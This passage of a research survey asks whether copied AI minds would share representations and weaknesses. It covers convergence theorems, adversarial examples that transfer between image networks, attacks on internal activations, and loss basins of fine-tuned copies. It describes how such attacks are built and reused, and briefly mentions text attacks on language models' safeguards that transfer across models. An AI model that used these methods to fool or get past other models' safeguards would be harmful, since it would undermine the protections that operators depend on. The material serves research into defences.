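K₁ and K₂ are tables of how often each network's training links each pair of states, adjusted for how common the states are, and δ is the spectral gap of the second table. Networks can therefore differ more if their training links different states or if the gap is small. In 300 randomly generated worlds, the actual distance was never more than 18 per cent of the limit, so networks may be much closer than the limit guarantees. In the four-state world, if dogs and buses appear together 20 per cent of the time in one network's training instead of 10, its best single coordinate doesn't change.

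In *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, Li (2026) objects that condition 4 fails when each pair is two observations of one scene, which is the kind of pair the criticized paper recommends. If each of the four states pairs only with itself, every coordinate has a correlation of 1. One network could then separate dogs from buses while another groups the beach dog with the street bus, and both would score perfectly. With 60 states and 8 coordinates, the perfect solutions form a 436-dimensional family, and rotations account for only 28 of those dimensions.

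The objection shows that convergence depends on links between different but related scenes. It doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem's formal version also allows pairs of such scenes. Real networks may get some of these links automatically, since similar photographs tend to produce similar activations, but the theorem doesn't cover that.

The paper's own experiments use another kind of JEPA, which pushes its embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). For these networks the paper assumes condition 4 without proving it, and Xu (2026), in *Good Views Are Not Enough*, found cases where it fails. The simplest case has two scenes, each with two possible observations. A network that represents only the scene produces two values, which fit a bell curve badly. A network that assigns 0.1 and 1.3 to the first scene's observations and −0.1 and −1.3 to the second's fits better.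 Its total error is below 0.369, compared with more than 0.417 for any network that represents only the scene. Every best solution therefore gives different values to observations of the same scene. Swapping two such values gives another best solution that isn't a rotation of the first.

These are tiny worlds with carefully chosen settings, so they show that convergence can fail, not that it often does. But according to *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), if the world's hidden variables follow bell curves, this kind of JEPA must recover them up to a rotation. No other distribution has that property in the class of worlds the paper considers.

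### Why language models fit the theorem badly

Language models learn by predicting the next token. *Proving and Improving* shows that this goal resembles a JEPA's, with the text so far and its next token as the pair, but it fits the theorem's conditions poorly. Both halves of a pair come from the same document, so they share the author's style as well as the subject. Common words such as "the" can follow texts about unrelated scenes, which links unrelated states. Even the best solution is unique only up to an invertible linear map, which can rotate the representation but also stretch it, changing distances. *Social-JEPA* (2026) points out that the same is true of JEPAs that predict one embedding from another through a trained predictor, a type the theorem doesn't cover.

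The researchers tested the effect of the pairs on photographs with five captions each. They trained text networks of the same size in different ways and compared them with a separately trained image network, using the mutual nearest-neighbour score:

| Training of the text network | Score |
|---|---|
| JEPA, with different captions of one photograph as pairs | 0.062 |
| JEPA, with altered versions of one caption as pairs | 0.047 |
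| Next-token prediction on single captions | 0.042 |
| Next-token prediction on two captions of one photograph | 0.043 |
| Chance | 0.010 |

Giving language models two captions together hardly helped them, so the JEPA's advantage didn't come just from information about which captions belonged to the same photograph. On a much larger dataset, a JEPA agreed with a vision model about as well after 21.6 million examples as a next-token model did after 900 million. These results support the paper's explanation for language models, which it presents as a prediction to test and not as a consequence of the theorem.

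Ignoring style can also make a model worse at predicting text. In an artificial task where an observation's wording helped to predict the next token, Xu found that a JEPA represented the scene more faithfully than a next-token model but was worse at predicting the token. A mind that has to use language well may therefore need to keep details that other minds don't share.

### When matching answers imply matching representations

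Theorists have also studied whether two networks that give the same answers must have the same representations. They call a representation identifiable if training determines it, except for a simple change such as a rotation.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a result for a large family of networks, including GPT-style language models and many image classifiers. These networks turn an input *x* into a representation *f*(*x*), and have a vector *g*(*y*) for each possible answer *y*. The probability of an answer is

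P(*y* | *x*) = exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*′))

where the sum covers all possible answers. The proof compares two networks that give identical probabilities for every input:

1. Divide the probability of one answer, *y*₁, by that of another, *y*₂. The sums cancel, and the logarithm of the result is *f*(*x*) · (*g*(*y*₁) − *g*(*y*₂)).
2. The second network gives the same probabilities, so this quantity is the same in both networks.
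3. If the representation has *m* numbers, choose *m* pairs of answers whose differences point in independent directions. This gives *m* equations, which are enough to work out one network's representation from the other's.
4. The solution is *f*′(*x*) = A*f*(*x*), where A is an invertible table of numbers that is the same for every input.

The proof requires more possible answers than there are numbers in the representation, a condition language models easily meet. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens but at most a few thousand numbers in each representation. The conclusion is weaker than the platonic representation hypothesis, because a linear map can stretch distances, so two models that give identical answers can have different nearest neighbours in their representations. The theorem also covers only the final representation before the output.

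Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to middle layers in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. If two networks have identical outputs, and their later layers change small distances by at most a factor of 1 + L, then their middle layers differ only by a rotation, a shift and an error proportional to √(2L + L²). This square root grows quickly at first, from 0 when L is 0 to 0.14 when L is 0.01 and 0.46 when L is 0.1. The result could help explain why a rotation worked so well for the middle-layer keys in *Plato's Key*, though Nelson and colleagues say that the condition on later layers is hard to test.

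They also distinguish whether repeated training gives the same representation each time from whether that representation matches the real causes of the data. Writers on convergence often merge these two questions. Someone attacking copied minds needs only the representation to be the same each time, whether or not it matches the real causes.

### Nearly equal answers, different representations

Separately trained networks never give exactly the same answers, so it matters whether the result still holds when the answers differ slightly. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved that it may not. They measured the difference between two networks' answers by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the networks assign identical probabilities and is closely related to the usual training error of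 language models.

They began with one network and built a second by rearranging which answers were next to each other in the representation. Then they made the answer vectors longer, which made both networks more confident. As the length increased from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the similarity between the representations never rose above 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

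This is possible because very unlikely answers hardly affect the KL divergence. For example, two networks may both assign almost all the probability to "cat" for a photograph, while one ranks "dog" second and the other ranks "spaceship" second. This difference would not show in their ordinary behaviour. But an attacker who alters the photograph just enough to change the answer might get "dog" from one network and "spaceship" from the other.

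The researchers saw something similar in image classifiers. In one network, the cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships, and in a retrained version it lay between cars and horses. The two networks had almost equal test errors, but their representational similarity was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the proof, because the researchers restricted each representation to two numbers, which leaves little room to place similar classes next to each other, and because the KL divergence between the networks was large, at 1.1. In a separate test on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations, which supports the capacity argument.

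A stricter comparison of answers does guarantee similar representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compared networks' logits, the raw scores that they convert into probabilities. If the logits are close, the representations must be close to a linear map of each other. The KL divergence can provide the same guarantee only if no answer is too improbable:

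(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

τ is the lowest probability that either network gives to any answer. If τ is one in 100,000, the factor in front of the KL divergence is about 53 million, so the bound is too loose to be useful even when the divergence is tiny. Comparing two copies' logits, including those for answers neither copy would almost ever give, is therefore a better way to tell how alike they are.

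### Shared concepts and shared causes

The theorems so far concern particular kinds of network, but two other lines of work try to cover any agent that predicts or acts well. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different minds would settle on the same concepts because most details of a system have no noticeable effect far away. For example, someone across the room from a container of gas may be affected by its temperature but not by the position of each molecule, so any mind that needs to predict the gas has a reason to represent its temperature.

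Wentworth and David Lorell made this more exact with the idea of a natural latent. A latent is something that an agent infers instead of observing directly, such as the bias of a coin that someone has flipped 1,000 times. It is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once the agent knows the bias, the first 500 flips provide no further information about the last 500.
- Redundancy: either half of the flips is enough to work out the bias, at least approximately. With 500 flips, the estimate is usually within about 5 percentage points.

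Suppose two agents give the same probability to every possible set of flips, and each has a latent that meets both conditions. Then each agent's latent must be at least approximately a function of the other's. The second agent can infer its latent from either half of the flips, so that latent contains only information the two halves share. By mediation, the first agent's latent contains all of this shared information. The same reasoning applies with the agents swapped.

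The theorem assumes that the agents already agree in their predictions, which is part of what a theory of convergence has to explain. It also applies only where natural latents exist, and how many everyday concepts qualify is still an empirical question. Even then, the theorem concerns the information in a latent, not how a network encodes it, so two networks could both contain the coin's bias and still have very different distances between their representations of the same inputs.

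In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it chooses well under a wide enough range of changes to that environment. A causal model describes which variables affect which others and how strongly. They proved this by showing how an observer could recover the model from the agent's choices.

Suppose an agent bets on whether a lawn is wet. An observer tells it that someone will turn on a sprinkler with probability *q*, and that otherwise a cover will keep the lawn dry. If the sprinkler wets the lawn 80 per cent of the time, the chance of a wet lawn is 0.8*q*, so a good agent starts betting on "wet" once *q* passes 0.625. The observer sees where the agent switches and divides 0.5 by 0.625 to recover the 80 per cent. By repeating this with many other changes, the observer can recover the rest of the causal model. If the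 agent is good but not perfect, the recovered model is approximate.

The main theorem assumes that the agent knows what has changed, that its decision doesn't influence the variables that determine its payoff, and that different circumstances call for different decisions. Few real agents perform well under every change the proof uses. The causal model also covers only variables that affect the agent's goal. The proof derives this model from the agent's behaviour, so two agents could store the same model in completely different ways.

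### What a different history can change

Each result leaves something free to vary:

| Result | What two networks must share | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence argument | Distances between events | Details that one network's observations leave out |
| JEPA theorem | The representation, up to a rotation | Features that training favours equally |
| Identical predictions | The final representation, up to a linear map | Distances and nearest neighbours |
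| Natural latents | The information in certain summaries | How networks encode it, and all other details |
| Causal-model theorem | The causes that affect a shared goal | How agents store them, and whatever doesn't affect the goal |

Two copies of a mind with different histories would usually see many of the same kinds of event, but in different proportions. Suppose a second copy lives in the household with the kettle but takes the dog out much more often, always at other times of day, so that the count in the table's last cell rises from 14 to 46. The squared distance between the kettle and the dog increases from 5.81 to 7.52, but the distance between the kettle and the tea is still 0.83, so both copies place the kettle next to the tea. Changing that would take a history in which different events happen together, for example in a house where boiling the kettle is the signal for a walk. If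 copies live in the same world and have to be good at many things, theory gives some reason to expect that ordinary differences in experience would affect how far apart they place things more than which things they place next to each other.

Bangachev and colleagues describe weighted sums of attributes in which only the attributes have to be the same for every network. The training goal can change both the weights and the directions in which a network encodes the attributes. Unlike separately trained networks, copies would begin with the same weights and directions.

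In theory, minds can differ more when they are limited in what they can do or perceive. A copy that only drives a car needs to represent only what affects driving, and Huh and colleagues accept that such specialists may never converge. A missing sense also removes distinctions, as the vague sentences did for the kettle and the tea, although a copy that loses a sense after training might keep the distinctions it learned earlier. Low capacity can also make copies differ if a network has to leave some features out and training gives it no reason to prefer one over another.

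Apart from the causal-model theorem, these results mostly concern inputs like those used in training. Even a perfect theory of how two networks converge on such inputs wouldn't show that an attack using unusual inputs works on both.

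## Whether one attack works on separately trained networks

According to premise 2, networks with similar representations can be exploited in similar ways. Since 2013, researchers have altered images until one network gets them wrong, then shown the altered images to another network. The reported share of these images that the second network also gets wrong ranges from almost zero to almost 100 per cent. Much of that variation comes from how far the attacker may alter the image and what the two networks have in common.

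### The first transferred attacks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer. They found one for every picture they tried, usually too faint for a person to notice. To test whether such changes exploit accidents of a single training run and so fail on other networks, they split 60,000 handwritten digits in half. They trained two networks with layers of different sizes on the first half, and a third, with the same design as the first network, on the second half.

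The table gives the percentage of digits that the second and third networks got wrong. The attack was designed to fool the first network and always did. Sizes are typical changes per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Change to the digits | Size | Second network (same training digits) | Third network (other training digits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.06 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
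| Enlarged attack | 0.1 | 98 | 43 |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

All three networks got about 2 per cent of unaltered digits wrong, so random noise did almost no harm and the enlarged attack did a lot of harm. Attacks in the other directions followed the same pattern. Enlarged attacks made on one network fooled another 96 to 98 per cent of the time when the two had trained on the same digits, and 22 to 50 per cent of the time when they had trained on different ones. Training on different examples of the same kind of thing gave these small networks some protection, but it was far from complete.

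### Patterns that people don't notice

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) offered an early explanation. It suggested that all these networks resemble the linear classifier that the same training data would produce. A linear classifier only adds up weighted pixels, and its weights come out much the same whichever part of the data it learns from. Networks that resemble it would therefore be fooled by the same changes to an image. The paper attributed a significant share of the mistakes that networks have in common to this resemblance, but not all of them.

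In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to the data. They define a feature as a function *f* that gives each input *x* a number. If the right answer *y* is written as 1 or −1, a feature is useful when *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero on average. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. They argue that ordinary training picks up any useful feature, including non-robust ones that people never notice.

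Suppose a network has to tell cats from dogs using two numbers. The first, *s*, describes ear shape and is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The second, *t*, describes a faint texture and is 0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs. An attacker who can change each number by up to 0.02 can reverse *t* but hardly affects *s*. If the network computes *s* + 200*t* and answers "cat" when the result is positive, a cat scores 1 + 2 = 3 before the attack and 0.98 − 2 = −1.02 after it, so the network answers "dog". The same change fools any network that adds *s* to more than 98 times *t*, however its neurons are arranged. A network that ignored *t* would be safe, but it would be less accurate if ear shape were sometimes misleading and the texture wasn't.

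To show that real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training picture so that an ordinary network classified it as something else, then gave it that label. In the strictest version, every class had a fixed substitute. All the dogs might be labelled "horse", for example, so the whole collection would look mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with the correct labels. It classified 43.7 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent after normal training. The visible shapes in its training pictures were all paired with wrong labels, so it must have learned to classify real pictures from the faint patterns.

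They also linked these patterns to transfer by training networks of five designs on the relabelled pictures, which they had made with a ResNet-50, a widely used image network. The designs that learned most from those pictures were also fooled most often by attacks made on the ResNet-50.

An attacker may not need a network to design an attack if the weakness is in the data. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues shifted images of handwritten 3s and 7s a fixed distance towards the wrong digit, along the line between the average 3 and the average 7. People could still read the digits easily. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2 to 39 per cent, a simple neural network's from 99.3 to 43 per cent, and a convolutional network's from 99.9 to 76 per cent. Training from a different random seed is unlikely to remove a weakness that comes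 from the data.

### Weaknesses that belong to one set of weights

Other attacks do depend on accidents of training. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish attacks on features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one set of weights. To tell them apart, they trained four more networks with the same design and data but different seeds, and averaged the four networks' outputs for each picture before and after the attack. An attack scores 1 if it changes the average output as much as it would change between two ordinary pictures of different classes, which means the attack has used a feature. A score near 0 means the average barely changed and the attack has found a bug.

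A sizeable share of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10 pictures were bugs when the attacker could make only tiny changes, but most used features when larger changes were allowed. Bugs were also easy to disrupt. The researchers designed one set of attacks not to transfer, then flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the attacked pictures. The network then classified about 86 per cent of them correctly again, while ordinary attacks still worked 95 per cent of the time after the same changes.

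Crawford and colleagues expect no sharp line between bugs and fragile features, and their method assumes that networks with different seeds learn nearly the same boundaries between classes. The distinction still shows how copies differ from separately trained networks. Each separately trained network has its own bugs, but copies of one mind start with the same weights, so they would at first share every bug and every fragile feature.

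### How far the weaknesses overlap

Many different changes to one picture can fool the same network. Tramèr and colleagues counted how many of these changes are fully independent, meaning at right angles to one another. As long as the network's error rises in a roughly straight line, the number is the square of the ratio between the largest change the attacker is allowed and the smallest change that works. If the smallest change that works is a third of the allowed size, nine independent changes will fool the network.

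For two simple networks that read digits, an average of 44 independent changes to the input fooled the first network, and 25 of those also fooled the second. Random mixtures of the shared changes fooled the second network 89 per cent of the time. Two convolutional networks shared far fewer weaknesses. On average, only 2 of the 15 changes that fooled the first also fooled the second, but random mixtures of the shared changes fooled the second 63 per cent of the time. An attacker needs only one shared weakness, so an owner who tried to make copies different would have to remove nearly all of the overlap.

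Tramèr and colleagues also built a case in which two accurate networks have no overlap. They trained two classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, a linear one and a quadratic one, which can multiply pixels together. Attacks transferred between them more than 60 per cent of the time. They then marked every image by setting two pixels in the centre to positive or negative values, with opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7.

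The product of the two centre pixels now gave the correct answer every time. The quadratic classifier used this product, but the linear classifier couldn't, because no weighted sum of two numbers shows whether their signs match. Both were still easy to fool. Ordinary attacks on the digit worked only on the linear classifier, and changing the signs of the centre pixels worked only on the quadratic one.

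This result disproves the general claim that any two accurate but vulnerable networks share their weaknesses. But it depended on an artificial dataset where the answer could be found in two separate ways, and on two classifiers that could not use the same way, so it may have little bearing on minds of a single design. An attacker could still fool both classifiers at once by making both changes to the same image. Differences between copies might therefore force an attacker to alter an input more, without forcing them to find a separate attack for each copy.

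### Stricter tests on larger networks

Many studies of transfer let the attacker change each colour value in a picture by up to 16 steps out of 255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) object in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that changes this large can cause errors just by damaging the picture. They therefore allowed only 4 steps, and used only pictures that every network had classified correctly before the attack. They compared ordinary networks with resistant ones, whose training included attacked pictures with the right labels. The table shows how often an attack with no special features to help it transfer caused an error.

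| Attack made on | Tested on | Success (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | The same network | 100 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Ordinary networks of three other designs | 2.8 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Resistant ResNet-50 | 0.4 |
| Resistant ResNet-50 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 5.6 |
| Resistant networks of four designs | The same networks | 14 to 42 |
| Resistant networks of four designs | One another | 5.8 |

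Ordinary networks of different designs therefore share little that a small, plain attack can use. Attacks designed to transfer did better, but the best succeeded only 14.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 71.9 per cent with 16 steps. Making a second network give one particular wrong answer was harder. The best attack did so 11.7 per cent of the time with 16 steps and 0.3 per cent with 4.

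The 5.8 per cent for resistant networks is low partly because these networks are hard to fool even with direct attacks. For each of the four, attacks made on the other three worked 12 to 23 per cent as often as attacks made on the network itself. The equivalent figure for ordinary networks is about 3 per cent, if direct attacks on them nearly always succeed, as they did on the ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues also mapped which pixels could change each network's answer. These pixels were scattered and differed from one ordinary network to another, but in resistant networks they clustered on the main object, so the maps overlapped. Training against attacks seems to leave each network with fewer weaknesses but a larger share of them in common.

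They found that attacks transferred much more often between purifiers, which clean up a picture before a classifier sees it. An attack made on one purifier worked on average 80.4 per cent of the time against eight others, which used filtering, compression or image-generating networks. All of these systems used the same classifier, an ordinary ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues argue that the shared classifier can't fully explain the transfer, because attacks made on weak purifiers transferred poorly to strong ones. But it probably contributed. That makes the result more relevant to copied minds, because an owner who gave each copy a different filter for its senses would still have nearly the same mind behind every filter.

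The same study covered systems that answer questions about pictures, each combining an image network with the same language model. Attacks transferred between systems with resistant image networks, but attacks made on a system with an ordinary image network transferred only weakly to a system with a resistant one. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reports that some text attacks on language models' safeguards also work across models.

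A transferred attack is stronger evidence of shared features when it produces a chosen wrong answer than when it produces just any error, because both networks must use the altered pattern in the same way. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, made attacks of the first kind on a ResNet-50, with the looser limit of 16 steps. Attacks on an ordinary version worked against another convolutional network on 77.9 per cent of pictures, but against an image transformer on 3.9 per cent and against CLIP on 0.4 per cent. Attacks on a slightly resistant version raised the rates to 84, 33.4 and 11.2 per cent.

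Springer and colleagues infer that a slightly resistant network relies on features that overlap with those of every ordinary network they tested, even though two ordinary networks may have little in common. As resistance increased further, attacks designed against the resistant network eventually transferred less well to ordinary networks, presumably because it had stopped using the fragile features that ordinary networks depend on. If this is right, testing attacks only between pairs of ordinary networks can understate how much those networks all have in common.

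Whether an attack transfers also depends on what the two networks have in common besides their task. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared networks that spot faked images and found that success depended heavily on which network the attack was developed on and which it was then used against. A shared design mattered more for one type of attack, and shared training for another. Detectors that had been through the same early training were especially likely to share weaknesses, which suggests that networks developed from a common original can inherit its vulnerabilities. The paper also warns that a failed transfer may only mean that the attacker developed the attack on the wrong network.

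### Attacks on the input and attacks on the internals

All of these attacks alter a network's input. Someone with access to a running network could instead alter its activations directly. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proved that the two kinds of attack transfer very differently between networks that compute the same thing.

They consider a network whose output is *w* · φ(*x*), where φ(*x*) is its list of activations for the input *x* and *w* is its list of output weights. A second network has the same activations and weights after a rotation, like the original and rotated versions of the toy network from the first section. The proof has four steps:

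1. The two networks give the same output for every input, including altered ones. An attack through the input therefore does exactly the same harm to both.
2. An attack on the internals adds a list of numbers δ to the activations, which changes the first network's output by *w* · δ. For a given size of δ, the change is greatest when δ points in the same direction as *w*.
3. In the second network, the same δ changes the output by *w* · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation that relates the two networks.
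4. The second change divided by the first is therefore *w* · (Q*w*) / ‖*w*‖², which is the cosine of the angle between *w* and its rotated version.

The toy network outputs 10 for the input (3, 1) and answers "yes" when its output is above 9.5. Its output weights are 2 and 1, so adding (−0.24, −0.12) to its activations lowers the output by 0.6, to 9.4, and the answer becomes "no". The rotated version has output weights of 0.4 and 2.2, so the same addition lowers its output by only 0.36, to 9.64, and the answer stays "yes". The attack keeps 0.6 of its effect, which equals the cosine of the rotation angle.

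With many neurons, far less survives. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the cosine is as likely to be negative as positive, so half the time the attack pushes the second network in the opposite direction. Ignoring the sign, its average size is about

√(2 / (πH))

For H = 4,096, a common width for a language model's layers, this is about 0.012, so a typical attack keeps about 1.2 per cent of its effect. The chance that an attack keeps a tenth or more of its effect is less than three in a billion.

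Separately trained networks aren't exact rotations of one another, so Gupta and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained ten image networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds and were all about 95 per cent accurate. They looked for a single change that would make a network misclassify 20 pictures of one class as another chosen class. They applied the change to the pixels in some trials and to the activations at one of four layers in others.

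Changes to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks that the researchers hadn't used to find them. Changes to the activations worked on the networks they were made for but rarely on others. These changes transferred best at the first layer, perhaps because the networks' representations had diverged least there. Using as many as seven networks at once to find a change to the activations didn't help it transfer to the rest. The pixel attacks succeeded much more often than Wang and colleagues' 2.8 per cent, but the networks here had the same design and training data as each other, and the permitted changes were larger.

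The theorem suggests that scrambling each copy's internal coordinates with its own rotation would keep an intruder from reusing a harmful change to one copy's activations on the others, but only while the rotations stay secret. Nobody has tested this on copied minds. In the toy network, an attacker who knows the rotation can turn (−0.24, −0.12) into (−0.048, −0.264), which lowers the rotated version's output by the full 0.6. *Plato's Key* showed that researchers can fit such a rotation even between separately trained models. Scrambling also does nothing to stop attacks through the input.

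### Whether similarity scores predict transfer

Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, found no consistent link between how similar two networks' representations were and how well attacks transferred between them. If similar representations gave networks similar weaknesses, attacks should transfer best between the most similar networks. The study used 20 image networks and 14 attacks, and checked for a link with four measures of correlation. Similarity scores (CKA) averaged 0.45 and ranged from 0.32 to 0.57 across pairs. A new score that compared only layers at similar depths did no better at predicting transfer.

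The test had little chance of finding a link between similarity and transfer, because most of the attacks transferred with average success rates of 89 to 94 per cent, leaving hardly any variation for similarity to explain. These rates are also puzzling, because attacks succeeded only about 87 per cent of the time on the networks they were made for. Some attacks may have appeared to transfer only because the second network would have got the picture wrong anyway.

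Klause and Bunzel found that a decision tree, a simple prediction program, could closely predict the success rates of some types of attack from the networks' similarity scores and numbers of layers. But the success rates of those attacks hardly varied, so always guessing about 93 per cent would usually have been close too. The clearest pattern in their data was that attacks made on small, simple networks transferred best, and that large, complex networks were the easiest to fool with attacks made on other networks.

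Security proposals already assume that attacks transfer more easily between similar networks. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, recommend that companies test a new network with attacks made on at least one network with a high CKA to it and at least one with a low CKA. They reason that similar networks share more weak directions, so a mixed set of test networks should reveal more of them. They report no new experiments, and Klause and Bunzel's results support the assumption only weakly. *AnchorRep* (2026) proposes protecting language models by pushing their representations apart.

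A different comparison may be more informative than CKA, which compares how two networks arrange ordinary inputs. An attacker looks for changes that affect one network but not another network or a person. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) measures whether the same changes leave both networks' representations nearly unchanged. It uses synthetic pictures that the first network represents almost exactly as it represents real ones, like those in Athanasiadis and colleagues' stricter stitching test. It then scores, from 0 to 1, how similarly the second network represents the synthetic and real pictures.

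The table compares pairs of CIFAR-10 networks with the same design but different seeds. The shared-invariance score depends on which network comes first, so the table gives both directions. The last column shows how often the two networks gave the same answer for the synthetic pictures.

| Pair of networks | CKA | Shared invariance | Same answer (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary | 0.97 | 0.61 and 0.56 | 52 and 35 |
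| Both resistant | 0.94 | 0.93 and 0.94 | 89 and 90 |
| One of each | 0.54 | 0.41 and 0.51 | 14 and 56 |

The two ordinary networks had a slightly higher CKA than the two resistant ones. Yet the ordinary networks often differed in which changes they ignored, especially in their later layers, while the resistant ones mostly ignored the same changes. Two networks can therefore have a near-perfect CKA and still differ in a way that determines whether an unusual input affects both. The result also fits Wang and colleagues' finding that resistant networks share more of their remaining weaknesses, although Nanda and colleagues measured what networks ignore, not whether attacks transfer.

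Even among the resistant networks, every pair's similarity score fell below 0.1 when the researchers chose synthetic pictures to make the two networks differ as much as possible. So for any two of these networks, it is possible to find inputs that one represents as the same and the other as completely different. Premise 2 is too simple if "alike" means a high similarity score on ordinary inputs. Attacks transfer when networks depend on the same fragile patterns, and ordinary similarity scores are a poor guide to whether they do.

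Nanda and colleagues also compared three methods of training networks to resist attacks. The methods gave about the same accuracy and resistance, but most pairs of networks trained by different methods had shared-invariance scores of about 0.5, compared with 0.93 for two networks trained by the same method. An owner who needs every copy to resist attacks might therefore preserve more variety by training them with several methods instead of one. Whether that would stop an attack on one copy from working on others is untested.

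## Copies that start from the same weights

Copied minds would be sibling networks, but nearly all the evidence so far compares independently trained ones. The best tests of premise 3, that siblings stay at least as alike as independently trained networks, include both kinds of pair in the same experiment.

### Loss basins

A network's weights can be pictured as a position in a landscape with one dimension for every weight, where height is the network's error. Training moves the network downhill. A loss basin is a low region of this landscape that one can cross in a straight line without climbing. To test whether two networks share a basin, researchers blend their weights:

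θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B

Here θ_A and θ_B are the two networks' weights, and λ runs from 0 to 1. The networks share a basin if every blend works about as well as the originals. If the error rises along the way, a barrier separates them, and its height is the largest amount by which a blend's error exceeds the weighted average of the two originals' errors. The test uses a straight line because a curved path of low error can usually join any two well-trained networks.

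The toy network from the first section has a barrier between its original and swapped versions, although both compute 3*a* + *b*. Halfway between them, both neurons compute *a* and both output weights are 1.5. This blend computes 3*a*, so it outputs 9 instead of 10 for the input (3, 1). A blend with a fraction λ of the swapped version outputs 3*a* + (1 − 2λ)²*b*. A barrier between unrelated networks may therefore mean only that their neurons are ordered differently.

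Siblings start with their neurons in the same order. Suppose an owner copies the original toy network and retrains only the copy's output weights, from 2 and 1 to 2.2 and 0.8. The copy now computes 3*a* + 1.4*b*, and the halfway blend computes 3*a* + 1.2*b*, midway between the original and the copy. If a barrier appears between siblings, it is better evidence that they work differently than a barrier between separately trained networks would be.

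Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) ran the test on image networks in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* They took a network trained on ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned copies of it on a new task, such as reading chest X-rays or recognising quick sketches. They also trained networks from scratch on the same tasks. They found no barrier between two fine-tuned copies, but they did find one between two networks trained from scratch, even when those networks began from the same random weights. In these experiments, a shared starting point kept networks in one basin only when it was a trained network.

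The fine-tuned copies also made more of the same mistakes, and their representations were much more alike. These are the CKA scores for the X-ray task:

| Pair of networks | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fine-tuned copies | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| A fine-tuned copy and its parent | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Two networks trained from scratch | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

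The scores for networks trained from scratch are far below those in most CKA studies, so the size of the gap may be partly due to how the researchers calculated it. But the order of the scores directly supports premise 3, because networks that started from the same weights were more alike at every depth than networks trained from scratch.

The copies were also more like each other than like their parent. Both had learned to read X-rays, which seems to have moved them in partly the same direction. The distances between weights are consistent with this. On a task with ordinary photographs, each copy ended up about 165 units from the parent. The two copies were 193 units apart, less than the roughly 233 expected if they had moved in unrelated directions. Two networks trained from scratch were 815 units apart. On the X-ray task, the gap between the two kinds of pairs was much smaller, with the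 copies 200 units apart and the networks trained from scratch 255.

Neyshabur and colleagues compared copies that had learned the same new task. They didn't blend, say, a copy that reads X-rays with one that recognises sketches. Copied minds with different histories would not have a shared task to keep them similar, and the results don't show how different two copies' training must be before a barrier appears.

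The researchers found that copies made from earlier saved versions of the parent, beyond a certain point in its training, were just as accurate after fine-tuning as copies of the fully trained parent. They connect that point with the parent's entry into its final basin. If the same holds for digital minds, copies of a mature mind would probably start deep inside a common basin, and an owner who wanted variety would do better to separate the copies early in training.

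### When siblings settle in different basins

Results for language models were less uniform. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examined copies of BERT, an early language model, that had been fine-tuned to classify text. For each task, the copies differed only in a random seed, which set the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. Some pairs still had large barriers between them. On all three tasks, the copies formed distinct clusters, with barriers between clusters but little or no barrier within each one.

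One task was judging whether one sentence implies another. Copies from different clusters could do similarly well on ordinary test sentences but fail on different trick questions. Copies in the smaller cluster tended to ignore word order, so they might accept that "the dog scared the cat" implies "the cat scared the dog". Copies in the larger cluster paid attention to grammar but were more easily misled when the second sentence was a complete phrase from the first. They might accept that "if the dog barked, the cat ran" implies "the dog barked".

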